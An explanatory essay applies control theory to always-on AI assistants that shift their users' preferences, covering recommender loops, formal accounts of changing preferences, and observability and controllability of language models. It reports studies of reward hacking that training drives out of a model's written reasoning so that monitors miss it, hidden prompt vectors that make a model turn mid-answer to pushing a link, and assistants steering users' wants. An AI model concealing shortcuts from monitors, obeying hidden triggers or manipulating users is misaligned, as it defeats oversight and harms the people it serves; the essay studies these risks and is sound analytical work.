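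The strength *α* affects her lag but not the gap between her and the assistant's model. With the default settings of the paper's simulations (*α* = *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), she is 40 steps behind her circumstances, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence. The assistant's model is 10 steps behind her in both cases, so testing how well the assistant knows its user would miss the effect.

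Tomašev and colleagues call a related effect the trust trap. In their model, people use the assistant more when its picture of them matches, even if neither matches the world any longer, and sycophancy makes the gap look even smaller. Raising *λ* to 0.4, so that the assistant learns faster, would cut her lag from 40 steps to 25, though Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment may cause oscillation. The model also assumes that adapting to circumstances is good. They acknowledge that it can't distinguish healthy changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights, where holding on to older values would protect people.

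### What moves the assistant's setpoint

An assistant's setpoint has several sources, and the user changes them at very different rates. A note in its memory that she prefers shorter weeks can change overnight, but what the model learned in training can't. Tomašev and colleagues point out that training on human feedback fixes the signal when the developer collects the data, so the deployed model keeps optimising for people's preferences as they were then. For that part of the setpoint, *d* is zero until the next retraining.

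Retraining then moves the assistant's setpoint toward whatever users in general rate highly, and one person among millions has almost no effect on that. As with the default meeting length, the ratings may also reflect what the assistant has already done. If most users have got used to 50 hours, they will rate a 50-hour calendar well.

The provider also has aims. Some are deliberate values, such as the written principles that developers train models to follow. When Tomašev and colleagues extend their model by adding such principles as a constant pull on every assistant, groups of users become more alike even if they don't influence each other. Other aims are commercial. Carroll, Foote and colleagues warn in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that companies build AI under economic incentives that will often conflict with users' well-being. Competition limits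 this because dissatisfied users can leave, but users whose wants have changed may no longer be dissatisfied.

A provider's aim works like an anchor. Suppose the assistant's setpoint moves toward the calendar as before, but also moves a share *q* of the way back to 50 in each round. If nothing similar holds the user's setpoint, the calendar again ends at 50, however small *q* is. The setpoints and the calendar could otherwise settle at any shared value, but the anchor keeps pulling them until that value is 50.

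The user needs an anchor of her own to prevent this, such as a contract, a family or a firm habit. Suppose her setpoint moves a share *p* of the way back to 40 in each round. Against an assistant fixed at 50, the calendar then settles at the same weighted average as before, but with her gain reduced to *kH* × *p*/(*e* + *p*). If *p* equals *e*, her gain of 0.1 counts as 0.05, and the calendar settles at 48.9 hours. Her setpoint settles at 44.4, so she still notices that the calendar is too full and makes edits, though fewer than if her setpoint had not moved.

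### Recommenders and the opinions of their users

Recommendation systems on websites went through this kind of loop long before always-on assistants did. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled one person who reads a news site about one issue. Her opinion *o* lies between −1 and 1, and each article takes a position *a* of either −1 or +1. After each recommendation,

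next *o* = *αo*₀ + *βo* + *γa*

where *o*₀ is her original opinion and the three weights add up to 1. The term *αo*₀ is an anchor like the one above. She clicks with probability ½ + ½*oa*, so she clicks more on articles she agrees with. The recommender has no opinion and only tries to collect clicks. It usually shows the position that has had the higher click rate so far, and shows the other one with a small probability *ε*.

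In the long run, one position dominates, and her expected opinion settles at

[*αo*₀ ± *γ*(1 − 2*ε*)]/(*α* + *γ*)

with the plus sign if the dominant position is +1. Take one of the paper's settings, with *α* = *γ* = 0.15, *ε* = 0.05 and an original opinion of 0.3. The formula gives 0.6 if positive articles dominate and −0.3 if negative ones do. A mildly positive reader can therefore become strongly positive or change sides, depending partly on chance in the early rounds. With these weights, both results are possible for anyone who starts between −0.9 and 0.9.

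The distortion also makes the recommender successful. A reader who starts neutral ends up at about 0.45 on one side or the other and clicks on 70% of the articles, compared with 50% if the site picked positions at random. Raising *ε* to 0.25 reduces the distortion to 0.25 but also lowers the click rate to 56%. Rossi and colleagues conclude that a site can use randomness to reduce the distortion if it accepts fewer clicks, but can't have the full benefit of personalisation without its effect on opinions.

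This model uses a deliberately simple reader, who is influenced even by headlines they don't read. Rossi and colleagues note that later research played down the concern about "filter bubbles", in which personalisation narrows what people see. Their result is mainly useful for showing that a system can move people's opinions a long way without being built to promote any particular opinion.

*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) extends the loop to many users who also influence each other. Because some users stay attached to their original opinions, the recommender can produce only a limited range of lasting opinions. Within that range, however, a controller that planned ahead to maximise engagement could shift opinions drastically.

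An obvious remedy is to reward engagement but penalise the side effects. In July 2026, Mariano and Frasca, in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, worked out when such a compromise makes mathematical sense. For one user and one topic, their condition is

*w*D + *w*P + *w*C > (*w*EN + 2*w*C)²/[4(*w*EX + *w*C)]

The weight *w*EN rewards engagement. The other four weights penalise moving an opinion away from where it would settle on its own (*w*D), extreme opinions (*w*P), recommendations far from the user's current opinion (*w*C) and strong recommendations (*w*EX). If those four are all 1, *w*EN has to stay below about 2.9.

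Mariano and Frasca construct examples above that limit in which optimal recommendations exist but still let opinions grow without bound. In another example, recommendations can approach the best score but never reach it. At the limit itself, an opinion can diverge without affecting the score, so doing nothing counts as optimal. Constant influences, such as people's inner beliefs, can cause two more problems. Correcting for them can leave an instability in place, or no steady correction may exist.

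Real opinions don't grow without bound, and the analysis assumes a recommender that knows everyone's opinions and can make recommendations of any strength. The examples are also constructed, so they don't show how often real platforms have these problems. But they show that adding a small penalty for side effects to a large reward for engagement may accomplish nothing.

### Which wants count?

Suppose the user ends up at 50 hours and likes it. She would now say the assistant served her well, but she would have said the opposite before her setpoint moved. The equations describe how it moved, but they don't determine which judgment is right.

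Carroll and colleagues formalize the problem as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It consists of a set of world states, a set of actions, a set Θ of possible states of mind, a reward function *R*θ for each state of mind *θ*, and a rule for how the AI's actions change both the world and *θ*. The same person can therefore score the same event differently at different times. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would score the first showing at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he would then score each later one at +100. If his opinion at the time determines each score, converting him yields a positive total from the third showing on.

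The paper compares eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and finds a flaw in each:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Locks in old wants, and can still change the person |
| The person they would have become without the AI | Gives up on any improvement beyond that |
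| The person at each moment, with a ban on influence | Often leaves the AI little or nothing to do |
| The person at each moment, one step ahead | Still permits quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One version singled out as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Recommenders that maximise clicks resemble the top row. Training on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the second row, which Carroll and colleagues describe as "carte blanche" for influence. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that relying on the person at the start is less safe than it seems. In the example, a man most wants to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a life that he then dislikes, and keeps him there.

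The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy *π* is unambiguously desirable if

*EU*θ(*π*) ≥ *EU*θ(*π*noop) for every *θ* in Θ

where *EU*θ is the expected total reward as judged by *θ*, and *π*noop is the policy of never doing anything. Every version of the person must find the AI at least as good as its absence. Among the policies that pass, the AI should choose one that can't be made better for any version without making it worse for another.

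This tends to lead to inaction, because the more ways an assistant could change its user, the more versions of her have a veto. Suppose that each version judges a week only by its distance from her own setpoint, and that without the assistant she would work 40 hours. The version who wants 40 is already satisfied, so she vetoes every change. The assistant can act only if the starting point is bad for every version. Suppose instead that a manager's invitations would keep the calendar at 54 hours. The versions who want 40 and 50 then both prefer anything from 46 up to 54, and the assistant should choose something between 46 and 50. But if she could also become someone who wants 55, that version rejects anything below 54, and the assistant again has to do nothing.

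Carroll and colleagues accept this consequence. If no action is good for every version of a person, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. That is a reasonable answer for a product still in development, but it helps less with an assistant that has run for a year, because switching it off doesn't return the user to the life she would have had without it.

### Five limits on influence

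Kanwal and Tran consider influence natural and unavoidable, so they set limits on it instead of comparing everything with inaction. The AI should maximise its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only with policies that satisfy five constraints:

| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ *γ*ᵗ*D*coh(*θ*ₜ, *s*ₜ) ≤ *ε*coh |
| Reflective endorsement | *D*refl(*τ*; *θT*) ≤ *ε*refl |
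| Bounded influence | Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ*max at every step, with Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[*θ*ₜ] under *π*, E[*θ*ₜ] under *π*₀) |
| Epistemic integrity | E[ℰ(*b*ₜ₊₁)] ≤ ℰ(*b*ₜ) for every belief *b* that shapes preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | In words only: the less certain the AI is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open |

The sums run over all steps *t* up to the final step *T*. *D*coh measures conflict between the layers of preference in the situation *s*ₜ, and *γ* can make later conflicts count for less. *D*refl measures how dissatisfied the person is when she looks back on the whole history *τ* with her final preferences *θT*. The distance *d* compares her expected preferences under the AI's policy *π* with those under a baseline policy *π*₀, and ℰ is the factual error in a belief. The remaining symbols are tolerances that someone has to choose.

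The same influence that changes the user's calendar can also lead her to endorse the change. Suppose we measure dissatisfaction as the distance between the final calendar and her final setpoint, and tolerate one hour. In the run with the assistant fixed at 50, the distance at round 10 is 5.7 hours, so the assistant fails. From round 54 onward, the distance is below one hour, so it passes. The only improvement for her in between is that she got used to the calendar, so the test penalises the assistant's influence only until she has mostly adapted to it.

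Kanwal and Tran mention two alternatives, requiring endorsement over a whole window of time or adding up regret with a discount. Either could count her objections at round 10. But an assistant that moved her setpoint slowly could also pass the window test. If it kept the calendar one hour above her setpoint, the setpoint would rise by 0.05 hours per round. After 200 rounds she would want 50 hours, though the calendar would never have been more than an hour from what she wanted. A strict window would also rule out some changes that people are later glad they made, such as giving up smoking, because people are miserable halfway through.

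**Bounded influence.** The patient assistant would fail this constraint, which limits how far her setpoint can move from where it would have been otherwise. If she would have gone on wanting 40 hours and *δ*max is 2, her setpoint may never pass 42, even if she endorses the change. This is the best reply to the problem of manufactured endorsement, because a policy has to satisfy all five constraints and this one doesn't depend on what she says at the end.

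The formulas need some repair, however. Kanwal and Tran intend *δ*max to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline, so her setpoint could jump by two hours in a day. The budget *B* is too strict, because a permanent shift of even one hour uses up one more unit every round and eventually exhausts any budget.

Comparing averages leaves a larger loophole. Rossi and colleagues' recommender moves a neutral reader's opinion to about 0.45 or −0.45, and the two seem equally likely in their simulations. Her expected opinion is therefore zero, the same as with random articles, so the recommender passes the test even though it distorts every reader's opinion. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would close this loophole.

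The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing with no intervention is inadequate if the person was already on a harmful path, such as addiction. For a tutoring system, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline. A user heading for burnout at 60 hours might need more influence than the constraint allows, but a provider could use that argument to justify almost any influence.

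A test of coherence would detect an assistant that fills the evenings of someone who values time with her family. But the conflict measures Kanwal and Tran suggest are symmetric, so she could also become coherent by caring less about her family. Epistemic integrity concerns the assistant's effect on her beliefs as well as the truth of what it tells her, so it covers misleading selections of true facts. It doesn't cover habituation, because a user can come to want 50 hours without believing anything false. Empowerment would preserve her ability to go back to 40. However, she becomes easier to predict as her setpoint approaches the hours on her calendar, and an assistant that mistakes this predictability for knowledge of what she really wants will see less reason to keep her options open.

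Kanwal and Tran argue that any assistant already reflects some judgment about which changes are acceptable, and that writing the tolerances down lets people dispute them. They don't claim that these constraints are the only correct ones. They also propose that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, which would place always-on assistants under some of the strictest.

Tomašev and colleagues cite another way to judge a changed person, Richard Pettigrew's view that a rational choice gives some weight to one's past, present and expected future values. If a user wanted 40 hours and now wants 50, both wants get equal weight, and discomfort grows with the square of the distance from each, then the best calendar is 45 hours. The final self no longer decides alone, but the assistant still has a reason to move the user's wants toward its target, because the new wants count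 too. To weaken that incentive, someone would have to give less weight to wants the assistant produced, which requires knowing which ones those are.

The user can also have preferences about how her wants change. She might be glad to work more because she has come to enjoy the job, but not because a full calendar has worn her down. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism can't express this directly, because its reward functions evaluate events and not the change from one reward function to another. They suggest that adding such evaluations could capture legitimacy and autonomy better. If she held this kind of preference at both 40 and 50 hours, she could like working 50 hours and still object to how she came to want it. An assistant might weaken this preference too, but it probably changes more slowly than her idea of a normal week.

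## Observability: what each side can learn about the other

A user who doesn't want to drift toward 50 hours first has to find out that the assistant is aiming there. She sees its bookings and it sees her edits, but neither sees the other's goal. A system is observable if someone who knows its rules can work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs over a finite time.

### The rank test

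Linear systems have an exact test for this, which *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) sets out before applying related ideas to a language model. Let the vector *z* hold the *n* quantities in the state, and let *y* be what the observer sees:

next *z* = *Az*,  *y* = *Cz*

If *z* is the starting state, the first reading is *Cz*, the next is *CAz*, and the one after that is *CA*²*z*. Each reading is an equation for the same unknown *z*. The observability matrix stacks *C*, *CA* and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank *n*, so that the readings give *n* independent equations for the *n* entries of *z*. More readings can't help a system that fails this test, because every later row is a linear combination of rows already in the matrix.

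In the calendar example, let the state be the calendar *x* and the assistant's fixed target *sA*. The user sees only *x*, so *C* is (1, 0). She knows her own edits and can subtract them, which leaves

next *x* = (1 − *kA*)*x* + *kAsA*

The observability matrix then has the rows (1, 0) and (1 − *kA*, *kA*). Its rank is 2 unless *kA* is zero, so two readings are enough to find the target. Suppose she knows that the assistant's gain is 0.4. If the calendar goes from 40 to 44 hours without any edits from her, those 4 hours are 40% of the distance to the assistant's target, so the target is 50 hours. If *kA* is zero, the target doesn't affect the calendar, and she would learn about it only after an update made the assistant act on it.

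Passing the test doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. If an unexpected invitation adds an hour to the second reading, her estimate of the target is off by 1/*kA* hours, which is 2.5 hours for a gain of 0.4 and 10 hours for a gain of 0.1. The lower the assistant's gain, the harder it is to estimate its target accurately.

Some quantities stay hidden even with perfect readings. Suppose the target is the sum of a habit from training and an adjustment from a note in memory. There are now three unknowns, but the matrix has rank 2, because both parts affect the calendar only through their sum. The user can learn that the assistant aims for 50, but not how much of that comes from the note. She can't delete the habit, but deleting the note and watching what happens would separate the two.

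### Being shown, being told and finding out

Observability means that what the user sees is enough to determine what she wants to know. It differs from transparency, which means showing her information, such as a list of the assistant's memories. An assistant can show her thousands of log entries unrelated to its target, but she can infer a target it never disclosed from two calendar readings.

The assistant's explanation of an action is another output of the system, and it may or may not depend on whatever produced the action. If the assistant writes that it booked a meeting "to keep the project moving", the user can check this only against other evidence, such as whether the assistant also books meetings in weeks when no project is waiting.

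In platform regulation, Rieder and Hofmann (2020), in *Towards platform observability*, use the term "observability" more loosely but make a similar distinction. They question the popular image of an algorithm as a black box that someone only has to open, and one of their three principles for regulators concerns the capacity to learn from what they observe. An assistant that changes with its user's edits illustrates the problem, because what an inspection finds may be out of date within days.

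### Four explanations for a 48-hour week

The rank test assumes that the observer knows the system's rules, including the assistant's gain. A real user knows neither the gain nor the target. Engineers use the term "identification" for working out such constants from a system's behaviour.

Suppose she wants 40 hours, her gain is 0.1, and the calendar settles at 48. She removes 0.8 hours per round, so something must be adding the same amount. By the weighted-average formula, the source could be a strong assistant with a mild goal (a gain of 0.4 and a target of 50) or a weak assistant with an extreme goal (a gain of 0.1 and a target of 56). Any other gain and target that satisfy *kA*(*sA* − 48) = 0.8 would produce the same result. So would an assistant with integral action and a target of exactly 48, or an idle assistant and a manager who adds 0.8 hours per round.

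She can tell these apart by behaving differently for a while. The table shows what happens if she edits as though she wanted 30 hours, with the same gain, and if she stops editing. The numbers are again illustrative.

| What keeps the calendar at 48 | She edits as if she wanted 30 | She stops editing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong assistant, mild goal (0.4, 50) | Rests at 46 | Rests at 50 |
| Weak assistant, extreme goal (0.1, 56) | Rests at 43 | Rests at 56 |
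| Assistant with integral action, target 48 | Returns to 48 | Returns to 48 |
| Idle assistant, busy manager | Rests at 38 | Keeps rising |

For an assistant without integral action, the two resting points also determine its gain. At 46 hours, she removes 1.6 hours per round instead of 0.8, so the assistant's push has grown by 0.8 while the calendar fell by 2, and its gain is 0.8/2 = 0.4. At 43 hours, its push has grown by 0.5 while the calendar fell by 5, so its gain is 0.5/5 = 0.1.

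The diagnosis matters because each case needs a different remedy. She should make a strong assistant gentler, correct a weak one's target, or talk to the manager about the invitations. Someone who saw only the 48 hours might conclude that the assistant was moderate, then return from a month's sick leave to a 56-hour week.

A user learns very little from a settled loop, however long she watches it, because a year at 48 hours gives her the same equation every week. She learns much more from a disturbance. If a holiday brings the calendar down to 30 hours, the strong assistant adds 8 hours in the next round and the weak one adds 2.6, so she can tell which she has by recording her first week back, without setting up an experiment.

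Deliberate experiments are slow and can change the assistant being measured. After one round of editing toward 30, the calendar is at 47 with either the strong or the weak assistant, because both are still responding to 48 hours. After two rounds it is at 46.5 or 46.2, a difference that ordinary invitations would easily hide, so she would have to keep pretending for weeks. An assistant that learns from her edits would lower its target during that time. Waggoner's suggestion of adding small random changes to a decoder follows the same logic as these experiments, and small changes in both directions would probably mislead a learning assistant less than a long pretence.

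### Hidden prompts in early language models

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) applied observability to language models in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, and as far as they knew, they were the first to do so. They tested GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, which are now very old, so the percentages they reported are mainly of historical interest.

A basic language model picks a next word from the text so far, adds it to the text, and repeats. Liu and colleagues show that its state is a sliding window of text, so anyone who can read all of that text knows the state. This may not hold if the model feeds vectors of numbers back to itself instead of words. They prove that some such models have states that nobody can reconstruct from the output.

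It can also fail if the provider adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model processes along with the user's text and that the user often can't see. Liu and colleagues studied four types of model with a hidden input the size of a single token. In Type 1, the input is a fixed token from the model's vocabulary. In Type 2, it is a fixed vector that needn't match any token. Types 3 and 4 have a simple memory, which stores a blend of the tokens the model rated most likely. Type 3's memory covers only the previous step, while Type 4's is a fading average of all earlier steps. For these two, the user knows the initial hidden input but not how many tokens go into the blend.

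The test was to give a model one user prompt, run it with each possible hidden setting, and compare the resulting texts over as many as 100 steps. The model is observable for that prompt if every internal trajectory produces a different text. None of the four types passed. For three of them, Liu and colleagues give the share of trajectories in the largest group that produced identical text:

| Hidden from the user | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
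|---|---|---|
| Type 1: a fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| Type 2: a fixed vector | 70% | 15% |
| Type 3: the size of a one-step memory | 80% | 30% |

These shares probably overstate the problem for a real system prompt, which may be thousands of words long and is meant to change the output. The models also always produced the most likely next word, so a small internal difference often had no visible effect.

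As with the calendar, a well-chosen input revealed more. Liu and colleagues searched for the user prompt that best separated 1,000 possible hidden tokens in GPT-2. The prompt they found cut the largest group of indistinguishable tokens to about 1%. However, they let the search use arbitrary vectors, which users can't type into a chat window.

In these experiments, each hidden prompt produced its own internal trajectory, but the user saw the same text regardless of the prompt. The provider could therefore set the trajectory, which the user couldn't see, by choosing the prompt. This doesn't mean that the provider could produce any internal state it liked, which is a question of controllability.

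Liu and colleagues showed how someone could abuse this by finding a hidden vector that makes a model answer normally at first and then change course. They could find one in under ten minutes on inexpensive hardware. When asked whether language models are dangerous, LLaMA-2-7B gave the same opening sentence with the harmless and manipulated prompts, but with the manipulated prompt it then told the reader to visit a link. Weeks of good bookings are similarly weak evidence that an assistant has no hidden instruction that applies only in December.

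### What text leaves out

Always-on assistants have more hidden inputs than those early models, because they also remember the user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes such an agent by the probability

*p*(*o* | *q*, *C*(*u*, *x*, *q*))

Here *o* is the visible answer or action, *q* is the request, and *C* is what the system assembles for that request from everything it has retained about the user *u* in the area of life *x*. The user never sees *C*, but she can infer its influence from the assistant's choices. Different requests can draw on different parts of what the system has retained, so a user who tests only calendar requests may learn nothing about what the assistant has inferred about her health.

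An agent's beliefs and values are also hard to infer from its behaviour. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tested whether neural networks could identify agents' belief systems from their actions. The belief systems were labelled with alignments from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as Lawful Neutral and Chaotic Evil. The best network was right 34% of the time, ranging from 23.2% for Lawful Neutral to 59.4% for Chaotic Evil. Agents with good alignments were among those that were hard to identify, because helpful behaviour can follow from several different sets of values. The paper warns of this problem both for interfaces that interpret users and for people who check AI systems. A larger network might do better, but if two sets of values lead to the same actions in every situation observed, no network can tell them apart by their actions.

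Users usually see only the text of a response, without the probabilities of its words, a record of where each claim came from, or a trace of what caused it. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) calls this a text-only observation model and describes it as a design choice rather than a technical necessity. It also suggests that the industry is moving toward showing less.

The model's operator can observe much more, which adds rows to *C* in the rank test. According to *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026), prompts and final outputs are no longer enough to detect risks, and operators can read warning signs directly from a model's internal activity. One such method detects high-stakes conversations using far less compute than a second language model would need to read the text.

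### A readout that training spoiled

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives observers another output to examine. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends checking this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that this method will miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to use it may be fragile.

Training on this output can spoil it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an estimate of the effect from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google looked for reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task) in a small existing run where training had put pressure on the written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated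 with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of hacks grew by 26% over the run, so that every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The openly discussed ones would fall from 89 to 80, while the silent ones would rise from 11 to 46. A monitor that read only the reasoning would show a modest improvement while the problem got worse.

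If training penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, a model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. The shortcut still earns reward, so training favours using it without mentioning it. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, hack-related mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports this explanation. Two runs are too few to show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

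OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings became unreliable in a similar way when the company trained on them. A user could cause the same problem on a small scale. If she complains whenever the morning note says the assistant has filled a free evening, the notes may stop mentioning evenings before the assistant stops filling them. She would do better to correct the booking than to complain about the note. Nobody has tested this with calendar assistants.

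Developers may also choose to give up the readout. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of OpenAI, cites a report by The Information that the company was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. Marcus argues that this could make monitoring difficult or impossible. If such a technique moved reasoning from words into vectors, the reassuring result about models whose whole state is text would no longer apply.

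### The assistant's view of the user

The assistant faces the same identification problem. When the calendar settles at 48 hours, it sees her remove 0.8 hours per round. She could want 40 hours and correct gently, with a gain of 0.1, or want 46 and correct firmly, with a gain of 0.4. If she wants 40 but the assistant assumes 46, it would offer her 46 hours as a compromise, 6 more than she wants.

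The assistant could find out whether the user is gentle or firm by adding meetings. At 52 hours, the gentle user removes 1.2 hours per round and the firm one removes 2.4. But she has to work the extra hours, and if her setpoint drifts toward the hours she works, the experiment also changes what the assistant is trying to measure.

Asking a user what she wants may change what she wants. Kanwal and Tran conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation." The wording and order of survey questions change people's answers. Some of the models they review treat a question as a measurement that alters a person's state, so asking two questions in the opposite order gives different results. A user might name a higher number of hours just after seeing her unfinished tasks than just after a question about her children. The rank test assumes that measuring the state doesn't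 change it, but asking a question may change it.

The assistant still has reason to ask, because an assistant that never asks also influences her through its bookings, and she can't object to a guess she doesn't know about. The assistant could vary the wording of its questions, ask on different days, and give less weight to answers that change with the phrasing.

Better inference makes an assistant more useful and better able to steer the user. In the earlier example where it does chores in return for accepted hours, an assistant that knows she wants 40 can leave her there or calculate how much help will bring her to 50. The estimate is the same either way, and only the assistant's goal differs. Kanwal and Tran add that a system that shapes preferences also helps generate the signals it is supposed to optimise.

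Keeping the assistant ignorant of what the user wants wouldn't remove the danger. Chasnov and colleagues' slope-tuning machine steered people without estimating what they wanted. An ignorant assistant would also serve the user worse. An explicit estimate that she can correct is safer, provided the assistant acts on it.

### A full log against a weekly summary

An assistant that logs every edit has an advantage over a user who gets summaries, but a smaller one than the size of the log suggests. A year of identical weeks gives the assistant no more information than it gives her. The advantage comes from the unusual weeks, because the assistant can retain exactly how she edited after each holiday, illness and deadline, while she probably remembers only that March was busy. The log also omits much that she knows, such as that she agreed to a meeting out of politeness and regretted it.

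The provider's advantage is larger, because it can read the model's internal activity, set the hidden prompt, and run experiments. It can give a thousand users slightly different versions of an assistant for one week and get more variation than one user could create in years. The resulting estimates describe the average user better than any particular user, but the assistant can adjust them using that user's own log.

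How much she learns from a summary depends on which numbers it contains. A report of "48 hours, no change" would be identical in all four cases in the table. If it also listed how many hours the assistant had added, she could rule out the manager but couldn't tell the strong assistant from the weak one. If it listed those hours for every week next to the calendar's total, a holiday or two would let her estimate the assistant's gain and target without having to pretend anything. Those two columns of numbers are far less than a full log, which fits Amo Alonso and Pavone's point that engineers can correct a system by sensing a few relevant quantities.

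If the assistant writes the summary, however, it is another output that may not reflect the state. In a forum thread titled *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, a developer reported that the rudeness appeared only in the summaries, not in the raw reasoning. This is an anecdote about tone, but if summarizing can add rudeness, it can presumably also leave things out. Separate software could compile the two columns from the calendar's edit history, so she wouldn't have to rely on the assistant's account of itself.

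No summary of past behaviour would reveal an instruction that hasn't taken effect yet. Finding one requires varying the inputs widely, which outside researchers with many test accounts could do more easily than one user with limited time. The law has started to move in this direction for online platforms. *Outside the Black Box*, a paper on the European Union's Digital Services Act, finds that new observability rules are beginning to complement the familiar transparency requirements. It describes Rieder and Hofmann's aim as structural, real-time access to the means by which platforms produce knowledge. For an always-on assistant, such access would have to include the ability to run experiments. Researchers would also need test accounts with months of history, because an assistant on a new account has little hidden state to find.

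## Controllability: what each side can still change

A user who has worked out that the assistant is aiming for 50 hours may still be unable to do anything about it, just as a bus passenger can read the speedometer but can't slow the bus. The reachable set contains every state or output that a party can bring about from a given start with its inputs. A system is controllable by a party if that party's inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time.

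### The rank test for control

Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave linear systems a test for controllability that mirrors the one for observability. Let *z* hold the *n* quantities in the state, and let *u* be the input:

next *z* = *Az* + *Bu*

An input *u* changes the state by *Bu* in the next round, and the effect becomes *ABu* a round later, then *A*²*Bu*. Over *n* rounds, the inputs can add any combination of the columns of *B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix with these columns has rank *n*, because the combinations then cover every state.

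Suppose the user faces an assistant with integral action. Let *q* be the running total of hours by which the calendar has fallen short of 50, *kI* the share of this total that the assistant adds to each correction, and *u* the hours she adds by hand, which is negative when she removes some:

next *x* = *x* + *kA*(50 − *x*) + *kIq* + *u*

next *q* = *q* + (50 − *x*)

The controllability matrix has columns (1, 0) and (1 − *kA*, −1), so its rank is 2 whatever the gains are, and the system is controllable. If nothing limits her edits, she can bring the calendar and the running total to any values within two rounds.

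She still makes no progress if she removes 1 hour in every round, as the table shows for *kA* = 0.4 and *kI* = 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, as in the rest of the calendar example.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 50 | 49.0 | 48.4 | 48.1 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 49.9 | 50.3 | 50.0 |

The calendar dips by less than 2 hours and then returns to 50, because the assistant cancels her edits as it would any steady disturbance. Controllability means that she can reach a given state, but it doesn't guarantee that she can stay there. She can reach 40 hours in a single round by removing 10, but to stay at 40 she has to remove 4 hours in the next round, 5 in the round after that, and one hour more each round from then on.

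### Lasting effect, effort and limits

A yes-or-no test is evidently too weak, so engineers also measure how much a steady input changes the output in the long run. If the assistant has no integral action and a gain of 0.4, each hour the user removes per round eventually keeps the calendar 2.5 hours lower for as long as she continues. With a gain of 0.1, the reduction is 10 hours. With integral action, there is no lasting reduction.

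Another measure is the effort needed to reach a state. The controllability Gramian over *T* rounds is the matrix

*W* = Σ *A*ⁱ*BB*ᵀ(*A*ᵀ)ⁱ, with *i* running from 0 to *T* − 1

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The least energy that can bring the system from rest to a deviation *z* is *z*ᵀ*W*⁻¹*z*. Energy here is the sum of the squared inputs, so one 10-hour edit costs 100 while ten 1-hour edits cost only 10. The next table applies both measures to a user who starts at 50 hours, wants 40, and has as many rounds as she likes to get there.

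| Assistant | Lasting effect of removing 1 hour per round | Least energy to reach 40 once | Removal needed to stay at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.1 | 10 hours | 19 | 1 hour per round |
| Gain 0.4 | 2.5 hours | 64 | 4 hours per round |
| Gain 0.4, with integral action | None | 50 | 1 hour more every round |

Integral action lowers the energy needed to reach 40 but makes it much harder to stay there. The lowest-energy route first adds up to 1.7 hours per round, which shifts the assistant's running total so that it pushes for shorter weeks. The route ends by removing up to 5 hours per round while the assistant is still pushing in that direction. The lower energy is therefore a misleading measure of whether integral action helps her.

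Her time and authority are limited too. If she can remove at most 6 hours per round and the assistant has a gain of 0.4, she can keep the calendar as low as 35 hours. If the assistant also has integral action, she can hold the calendar at 45 hours for ten rounds before she reaches her limit and it climbs back to 50.

### How far a prompt can steer a language model

Users also steer assistants with words, and researchers began to apply controllability to language models in 2023. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether a person can steer a chatbot to any meaning, defined as a set of sentences that the model treats as equivalent. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model produce it almost surely in finitely many steps. They conclude that well-trained chatbots are controllable in the space of meanings,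 but their argument assumes that any meaning can be traced back to a prompt that produces it and does not rely on tests of steering. Soatto and colleagues also point out that a skilled adversary could exploit this controllability, and that designers could use it to keep a chatbot away from harmful states.

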